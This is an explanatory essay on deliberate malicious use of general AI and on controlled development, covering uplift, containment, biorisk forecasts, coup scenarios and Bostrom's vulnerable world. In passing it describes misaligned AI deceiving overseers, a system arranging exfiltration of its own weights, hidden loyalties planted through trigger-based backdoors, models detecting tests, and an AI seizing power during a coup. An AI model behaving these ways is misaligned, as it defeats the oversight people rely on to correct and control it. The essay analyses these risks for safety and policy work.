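# Deliberate malicious use of AGI and the case for developing it in controlled settings

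## What malicious use and controlled development mean

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) means using it to cause harm intentionally. Those responsible may be fraudsters, terrorists, a state's security services, or the people who built and control the system. General-purpose AI has increased the concern because one model that writes software, explains chemistry and drafts letters can serve many different schemes, and much of what makes it useful to a network engineer also makes it useful to someone breaking into networks. Some researchers, companies and governments therefore conclude that developers should adopt controlled development, which includes building the most capable systems in secured places, testing them in isolation and releasing them in stages.

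### General AI in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, programming and writing. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, requires human-level performance on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) plans for a system as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

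Which systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the AI systems in a 2025 evaluation had a strong command of knowledge but failed the well-educated-adult test, because the test requires parity across all the abilities it covers and they were poor at storing long-term memories. A model can help with one sort of crime long before it equals people at everything else, so the term "general AI" covers today's general-purpose models as well as AGI. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

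Frontier models now do much of their work as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) dates the change in programming to November 2025, when coding agents first gave him the right result by default. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Four months later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in the company's safety rules.

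AI progress is uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done and grades each task by how long people took. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months in the original measurements. The same update found that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities of public models are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

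### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI can do harm by who, if anyone, has bad intent. If a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, that is misuse. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, that is an accident, since nobody intended the harm. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers confident answers that pass their checks but that it has learned are wrong. Vetting and monitoring users helps against misuse, and ordinary safety engineering helps against accidents. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of treating the AI as an untrusted insider.

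The MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier classifications, makes a similar distinction. It now contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, each coded by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), by intent, and by whether it arises before or after deployment. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The most common combination, at 18% of all risks, is a human causing harm intentionally after deployment, like the hacker. An AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment, like the grid agent, accounts for 14%. An AI causing harm intentionally after deployment, the nearest match to misalignment, accounts for 5%.

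These percentages measure how often risk lists mention a type of risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are. Their "intentional" category also covers more than malice. It would include a company that sells a product knowing it will expose customers' private data, even if the company does not want that harm.

Whether the definition includes harm by developers matters more for the question of control. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes. That is a natural definition for a developer to adopt, but it leaves out the developer's own actions. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as intentionally using something to cause harm, whoever does it. The wider definition is better here because a government or an executive with lawful control of a model can also use it to harm others, and restricting access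 to the laboratory does not stop people who already have it.

Real events may fall into more than one category. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out a copy of it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that even an AGI aligned with human goals would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

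### Uplift and marginal risk

Most capabilities of general AI are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, knowledge that helps develop a medicine may also help develop a poison. A list of a model's capabilities is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will cause, so researchers instead consider uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than with other available means, such as the internet.

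*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of a person with AI and H is the performance of a person alone. The ratio can mislead readers who don't also see the two numbers behind it. If 20 in 100 novices complete a task unaided and 30 in 100 complete it with a model, U is 1.5. If 1 in 100 succeeds unaided and 2 in 100 succeed with the model, U rises to 2, although the model has added only one success instead of ten. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite whether the model helps one novice in 100 or 90.

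The choice of H matters as much. Bengio and colleagues say the usual comparison is between people with a model and people with some relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many of the capability thresholds companies and governments use do not specify whether the person in the baseline already has an AI assistant. It also found that leading organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Security Institute uses the word to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

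Deciding what to count as performance is also difficult. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and recommends recording the number and type of mistakes people make at each step, as well as whether they finish.

Marginal risk applies the same comparison to a decision about release. It is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other sources. If a criminal can get equivalent help from an already public model, releasing another such model adds little. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases accumulate. Each increase might look tolerable, but ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level raise it by 63% in total.

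### The four parts of a controlled setting

Controlled development restricts where a developer trains a model, how they test it, who may use it, and whether its weights can leave the development setting. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

Containment means keeping a model and its weights within a secured computing environment during training and testing. A common method is a sandbox, a restricted environment from which the model cannot freely reach the internet or other machines. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models, and using its strongest models to attack the environments' boundaries and find weaknesses.

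In the procedure that Shah and colleagues set out, the developer first tests the model without safeguards, on tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm. If the model fails, the developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability to help with such harm. If it succeeds, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help or that detect and block people who seek it. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the harmful help anyway. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

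**Who gets access.** A developer can keep a model inside the company, offer it through a single application, offer a programming interface that lets customers build it into their own software, let customers retrain it for special purposes, or let anyone download it. Staged release gives access to wider groups as evidence about the risks accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes such a sequence for one company, from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal use to external release with protections against misuse. Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. A developer can also release a model with some of its abilities blocked. Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release and two months later released Claude Fable 5, which Willison describes as a "defanged" Mythos that refused security work.

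A model's weights can leave its developer's control through publication or theft. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. The developer cannot later withdraw such an open-weight model or make users install a correction, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

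A capability can spread even if the model's weights never leave the developer's control. A competitor with enough access to a model's outputs can reproduce some of its ability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other developers may also reach the same capability independently. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability outside the developer's control, and it limits how long any control can keep the capability scarce.

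A developer can adopt some parts of controlled development without the others. It might train a model in a sealed facility and then publish the weights, or train it on ordinary servers and never give the public access.

### Five premises and the evidence that bears on them

The case for controlled development rests on five premises:

1. Some actors want to do serious harm.
2. General AI raises what those actors can do.
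3. Defences lag, so that for some time after a capability spreads, attackers gain more from it than defenders.
4. Nobody can undo a wide release.
5. Controls reduce harm by more than they cost.

The fourth is almost a plain fact for published weights. It is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the company can shut off access, though it cannot take back what users have already learned or built. The drawbacks in the fifth include research that outsiders cannot do and the exclusion of poorer regions. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights are often the only affordable way for those regions to take part in AI development.

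Anyone judging these premises faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. There are several kinds of evidence, but each is relevant to only some of the premises.

Theory can show whether the conclusion follows from the premises and which premise matters most, but not whether even one dangerous person exists or how much a model would help one. Forecasts are nearly the only source of numbers about catastrophes because they give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. These probabilities are the forecasters' judgements, and for rare events there is little evidence to check them against.

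Randomised experiments are the best evidence on uplift because they can isolate the effect of access to a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises reading any single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants. Trials in which volunteers work on a harmless substitute task also can't show how many people want to do harm.

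Tests of models are quicker, and developers can repeat them on every new system to measure both dangerous capability and the strength of safeguards. A high capability score does not show that a real attack would succeed. Low scores are also less reassuring than they used to be, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Observed misuse shows that malicious actors exist and use AI, but it is a poor guide to how many there are, because companies can monitor their own services far more easily than open-weight models running on private computers. Known cases also seldom reveal what the offender would have achieved without AI. Records of past staged releases and of containment inside laboratories can show whether controls held and what burdens they imposed in practice. However, developers often wrote these records themselves, and the records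 can't show what would have happened without the controls.

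## Scenarios and expert forecasts of malicious use

Several years before general-purpose chatbots existed, researchers began to describe how people might deliberately use AI to cause harm. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) noted that hundreds of papers proposed ways to make AI safe, but they knew of none about how someone might build a malevolent AI on purpose. They wanted AI safety researchers to publish attacks as well as defences, as computer security researchers do, so that defenders know what to expect. They left out design details that would help someone build a malevolent AI.

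Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven types of people and organisations that might want a dangerous AI. Militaries might seek dominance, governments might want to control their people or bring down other governments, and corporations might seek a monopoly. Criminals might want a machine to take the risk and the blame. Doomsday cults might want to end the world. The list also includes malicious hackers, would-be world rulers, psychopaths who want a place in the history books and depressed people who want an AI to kill them. The other two types, who may not want to hurt anyone, are people who ignore precautions to prove that AI is not dangerous and safety researchers who build a dangerous system to secure their own funding. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected many attempts, but they did not estimate how many people belonged to each type or how many of those could succeed.

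Pistono and Yampolskiy also pointed out that safety advice can help a malicious designer, because doing the opposite would often produce a dangerous system. For example, a developer should test a system before connecting it to the internet, check its goals for side effects, and think hard before putting it in charge of a power plant. A designer who wanted to do harm could skip these steps. They expected ill-informed designers to skip them by mistake, and they saw dangers in both secret development and openly published code.

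In one scenario, a malicious designer builds a harmful system from the start. Today the more common worry is that someone will misuse a general model that a company built for ordinary customers, since this requires far less money and skill than building one.

Brundage, Avin and 24 others, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. The paper sorts threats by what an attacker would target. Digital threats include automated hacking and fraudulent messages tailored to their victims. Physical threats include attacks with drones or hijacked self-driving cars. Political threats include mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated videos.

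"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats by making skilled labour cheap, so that more people could attack more targets. It also predicted new threats, such as attacks that no human team could coordinate, and expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. In email fraud, for example, a fraudster can send one crude message to a million people or spend an afternoon researching a single victim. If a model does the research and the writing, the fraudster could send individually researched messages on a large scale.

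Academic journals were slower to cover the subject. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed articles on the risks of AGI. They found 136 results, or 97 without duplicates. After screening these and following up references, they had 16 articles. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk-management standards, and one surveyed how people perceive the risks.

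Only three of the 16 articles specified what the AGI would do, and only one of those described a malicious AGI. According to McLean and colleagues' summary, that article used a model of "AI treachery" and looked for ways to prevent a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that has seemed cooperative acts against its overseers. It therefore seems to have been about misalignment rather than malicious use by a person. The review understates how much people had written, because it excluded books, conference papers, preprints and reports like the one by Brundage and colleagues. But it suggests that in 2020 there was almost no peer-reviewed work on how a person might misuse an AGI.

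### Outsiders and people who hold the weights

Sorting threats by the actor's access to the system helps show which control would stop which actor, unlike sorting them by motive or target. An outsider uses the system as any customer does, a thief or downloader has a copy of the weights, and an insider or ruler controls the system itself.

An outsider has to get help from an AGI through a service that the developer can filter, monitor and shut off. Most scenarios about terrorists start with such an outsider, and the usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recounts that the cult recruited scientists, had large resources and made the nerve agent sarin. Its attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people. The Center concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and plenty of money failed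 to build a true weapon of mass destruction.

People who worry about AI argue instead that a model might have made Aum's attack far worse, because the cult had the intent and the money but lacked the competence, which a model could have supplied. Whether they are right depends on what held the cult back. A model could provide knowledge that someone can write down, but it would help less if the problem was manual skill, equipment or poor organisation.

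Someone who has a model's weights can run it outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards, and a thief might also get a more capable model than any available to the public. But theft takes skill and resources that downloading an open-weight model does not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore focuses on classifying threat actors before a developer releases a frontier model's weights, because afterwards the developer cannot choose which of them get access.

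Both outsiders and people with the weights could also run an AI agent with a destructive goal. In 2023 an anonymous user told an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but it could do little else. A much more capable agent might copy itself to computers its user does not control, so arresting the user would not stop it. The case would begin as misuse but could come to resemble misalignment if the agent later did things that even its user did not want.

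### Insiders and rulers who control the system

Insiders and rulers decide what a developer's safeguards are, so they do not need to get past them. A government might use AI to censor and monitor its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a more extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize power. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

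*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, the dictator falls. The paper argues that AI could remove this check in several ways.

**Loyalty to one leader.** If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, the person they obey needs the consent of far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the armed forces. A head of state could press for military robots and drones that follow the leader's orders even when those orders break the law, and competition with other countries could lead the military to adopt them too quickly. Civilian systems loyal to the leader could watch opponents and spread propaganda.

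**Hidden loyalty.** Someone could train an AI that appears to serve the law and the public but secretly serves one person. The chief executive of an AI company might order AI workers to do this, so that no human employee would know. If the resulting systems helped build the next generation, they could pass on the loyalty. Eventually a government might buy military systems that all descended from a few compromised ones.

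**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could reserve the most capable AI systems for themselves, perhaps on security grounds, and use them to design weapons, plan a coup or hack into the military's autonomous systems. This could work even if the AI had no special loyalty to them, as long as it obeyed its authorised users. The plotters might not need to control all of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

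These routes need different defences. A law can forbid a military system that obeys only one leader, and inspectors can check whether the system complies. A hidden loyalty is harder to find, and Davidson and colleagues recommend technical audits to detect it. To counter exclusive access, they propose that AI projects share frontier systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That advice is in tension with controlled development, which gives fewer people access to powerful systems.

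The coup scenario depends on AI and robots that can replace most of the people a ruler relies on, and on institutions that let it happen. Some of its steps have partial support. For example, researchers have trained models to hide an aim until a particular trigger appears, so a hidden loyalty is technically possible. But the loyalty would also have to survive several generations of models and go undetected in military testing. The plotters would also have to act while they had exclusive access, before rival developers caught up.

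A plotter would also risk losing control of the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a coup attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A scenario can show how harm might happen and which safeguards would have to fail, but it can't show how likely the harm is. Added detail can mislead, because it makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has only about a 3% chance of succeeding. But there may be many other plans that nobody has written down.

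Forecasting studies try to estimate how likely such scenarios are. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, reached certain capabilities.

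The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| What the experts assumed | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
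| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The first row is the experts' overall estimate, which already includes the AI progress they expected by 2028, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. The rise to 1.5% is large for such a severe event. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

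The last row is the most relevant to controlled development. Experts thought that two safeguards together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Under the first, companies would keep the weights of frontier AI models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. Under the second, companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material would be legally required to screen their customers and orders. The combined figure does not show how much the controls on AI would achieve alone. The experts also had to assume that both measures were in place, so their forecast does not measure how likely governments are to adopt them.

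Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Because the 1.5% figure was conditional on AI reaching this level, this finding raises the question of whether to treat 1.5% as the actual risk now.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates after AI passed the virology test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts how likely an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different panels and slightly different questions.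 One possible explanation for the unchanged estimate is that the first panel treated success on the test as a sign of much broader abilities, which o3 turned out not to have.

The median also doesn't show how much the second panel disagreed. A quarter of its members put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. A government might reasonably do nothing about a 0.005% risk but accept burdensome controls to reduce a 1% risk.

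### Testing the forecasters

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel for predictions that, unlike forecasts for 2028, they could check within months. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a randomised trial of whether LLMs helped novices with laboratory work. Before the results came out, the panel predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for novices with only the internet and 27% for those who also had LLMs. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

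The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no clear benefit. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they also expected the success rate to double. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Still, the people who knew most about the work were the worst at predicting how novices would do, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

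Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would answer hard questions about virology, while those in the second overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. A forecast of catastrophe has to combine both judgements with guesses about who wants to cause an epidemic and whether anyone would stop them, so there is no simple way to correct it for a known bias.

The trial only slightly changed the panel's view of the overall risk. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial results, so some of this narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group.

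Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what trial results would raise their forecast. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would thus roughly double the forecast risk, which suggests that the forecasters saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. If half of the novices succeeded with AI, the median would be 1.3%. These answers are useful even if the probabilities are unreliable, because they show in advance what evidence would change the forecasters' minds. The panel did not expect either result soon, predicting a success rate of 7% with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030.

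None of these numbers is a forecast of malicious use alone. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as "human-caused" along with deliberate ones. The risk of a deliberate epidemic must therefore be lower than the total, but the published medians do not show by how much.

Waiting for 2028 will not provide much evidence about which estimate is right either. The chance that the year passes without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. At those rates, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by ten to one.

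### Predicting the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack

Smaller attacks are easier to study because they are more common. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, looks at how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper outlines two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

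Casper, interviewed in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), defined a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds were chosen because some laws on frontier AI use similar ones. The casualty threshold is far lower than the 100,000 deaths in the epidemic forecasts, though the 13 deaths in the Tokyo subway attack would not have met it on their own.

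Casper told Pazzanese that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one, meaning a model whose weights the developer keeps private. If so, controls on outsiders and on the release of weights would both matter. But the prediction rules out very little, because every model is either open-weight or closed. It excludes only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model, and after an attack, few people would describe the safeguards that had failed as good. The prediction would be easier to test if the criteria for a poorly safeguarded model were set beforehand.

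Predictions about how the first attack will happen also leave open whether one will happen. They can be tested only if an attack takes place, and even then only against a single case. The second attack might look quite different. Casper hoped the exercise would help to prevent an attack or, if that failed, allow a better-informed discussion afterwards so that it did not happen again.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an earlier paper that Casper co-wrote, sets a higher standard for claims about risk. It argues that a confident answer to whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. The pre-mortem helps with building the threat model, but testing it requires experiments and tests of actual AI models.

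Many terrorism researchers expect less dramatic changes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (May 2026) argues that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical and are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. It notes that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

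Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, think AI makes the worst cases worse but has only a moderate effect on the more likely ones. They also note that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised, so tools that make it easier to plan and prepare an attack are especially useful to these groups. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram said they began using AI years ago.

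These views are compatible with the epidemic forecasts, because AI could change most terrorism only gradually and still raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 1.5%. The history of terrorism is a good guide to what most groups will do, but we can infer little from it about what a rare group like Aum could do with better help.

Attackers' preference for cheap and reliable tools is more reassuring about some attacks than others. A chatbot is cheap and easy to use, but a biological weapon still requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Many cyberattacks need little more than a computer and an internet connection, so AI could remove a larger share of the obstacles to them.

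## The argument for controlled development, and the case against it

The case for controlled development can start from the claim that a very small share of people would cause a catastrophe if a tool made it easy enough. This claim does not require predicting who will attack or how. Simple arithmetic then shows why the number of people with access could matter, why one developer's caution may not be enough, and how much time a delayed release gives defenders. The worked examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning.

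### Many users, each with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe

Suppose that N people can use a model and that each has the same chance, q, of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If users act independently, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is (1 - q)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 - (1 - q)^N.

If q is 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk is about 9.5% with a million users and about 0.1% with ten thousand. Over ten years, these risks grow to about 63% and 1%. In either case, a developer who interviewed a thousand users at random would almost certainly meet nobody dangerous. Unlike vetting, restricting access lowers the risk even if the developer cannot tell which users are dangerous.

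The number q combines the chances that someone wants to cause a catastrophe and attempts it, that the model makes the difference between failure and success, and that nobody stops them. Safeguards reduce q rather than N. If they stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk from a million users would fall from 9.5% to about 1%, and harmless users would keep their access. A developer with reliable safeguards would therefore have less reason to restrict who can use a model.

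The formula assumes that users act independently, but they all depend on the same model. If the model can't help cause a catastrophe, no user can get that help from it, and if someone publishes a way around its safeguards, every user can try it. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model is useless for causing a catastrophe and a 1% chance that it is useful enough to raise q to 1 in 100,000. The average q is still 1 in 10 million, but the yearly risk with a million users is now 1% instead of 9.5%. With ten thousand users, the risk is about 0.1% in both cases, so limiting access to that number reduces the risk about tenfold instead of nearly a hundredfold.

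However, users' shared dependence on one model does not lower the average risk. In the 1% of cases where the model is dangerous, a million users would cause about ten catastrophes a year, which is a strong argument for testing before release. If tests could reliably identify the one dangerous model in a hundred, the developer could restrict it and release the other 99 widely.

The comparison also assumes the ten thousand users are a random sample of the million. Vetting should make them safer than a random sample, but dangerous people may try harder to get in. If they were ten times as likely as others to get access, the yearly risk from ten thousand users would be about 1% instead of 0.1%. People who pass vetting may also be more capable. A company that admitted only professional biologists would exclude most people with bad intentions, but a malicious biologist could do more with the model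 than a malicious novice.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument about dangerous technologies in the hands of many people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

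Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make. He argues that if they had been easy to make, secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world.

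Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have widely varying motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

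Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. That would be at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so everyone else's safety depends on these people lacking the means. Whether a technology removes that protection depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

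Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. A technology that let an ordinary person kill at least a million people might be about equally likely to let them kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. In the worst cases, one user is enough to cause catastrophe, so halving the number of willing users would reduce the risk only slightly.

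The same reasoning favours large restrictions over small ones. Bostrom's range of possible death tolls spans about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of people with access would cover less than a third of one order of magnitude. Cutting it to a hundredth would cover two, which on the same rough assumption might remove about half of the risk.

Bostrom sees such restrictions mainly as a way to gain time. A dangerous technology may at first require special equipment and training, so only people in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those people more closely could reduce the risk for a few years while governments prepare for when anyone can use it. A frontier model that runs only on its developer's computers is in a similar position.

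Bostrom thinks permanent protection would require extremely effective policing, stronger global governance, or both. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. But he does not conclude that governments should build such a system. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

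The hypothesis shows that a technology could be too dangerous for general access, but not that AI is such a technology. Bostrom leaves open whether any black ball exists, though he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and stresses the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. For AI, their disagreement depends partly on how far a model's advice could make up for missing materials and manual skill, which is the question raised by the Aum Shinrikyo case.

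### The unilateralist's curse

One company's restrictions achieve little if another company releases an equivalent model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how this can happen even if every developer wants only what is good for the world. The curse can arise when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. A harmful action then goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value.

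Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly favouring release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one releases. If they followed a majority vote instead, the chance of release would be only about 6%. The developers' judgement is equally good in both cases, but the most optimistic developer can release a model alone, while a vote for release needs at least three of the five.

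A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is -1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

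The curse is weaker when the harm is obvious. If the true value in the same model is -3, the chance that any of five people acts is below 1%. So developers are more likely to release a moderately harmful AI system by mistake than a plainly catastrophic one, provided their errors in estimating the harm are small compared with the harm itself. Those errors may be large, since the experts in the forecasting studies above disagreed about the risk by a factor of 200 or more.

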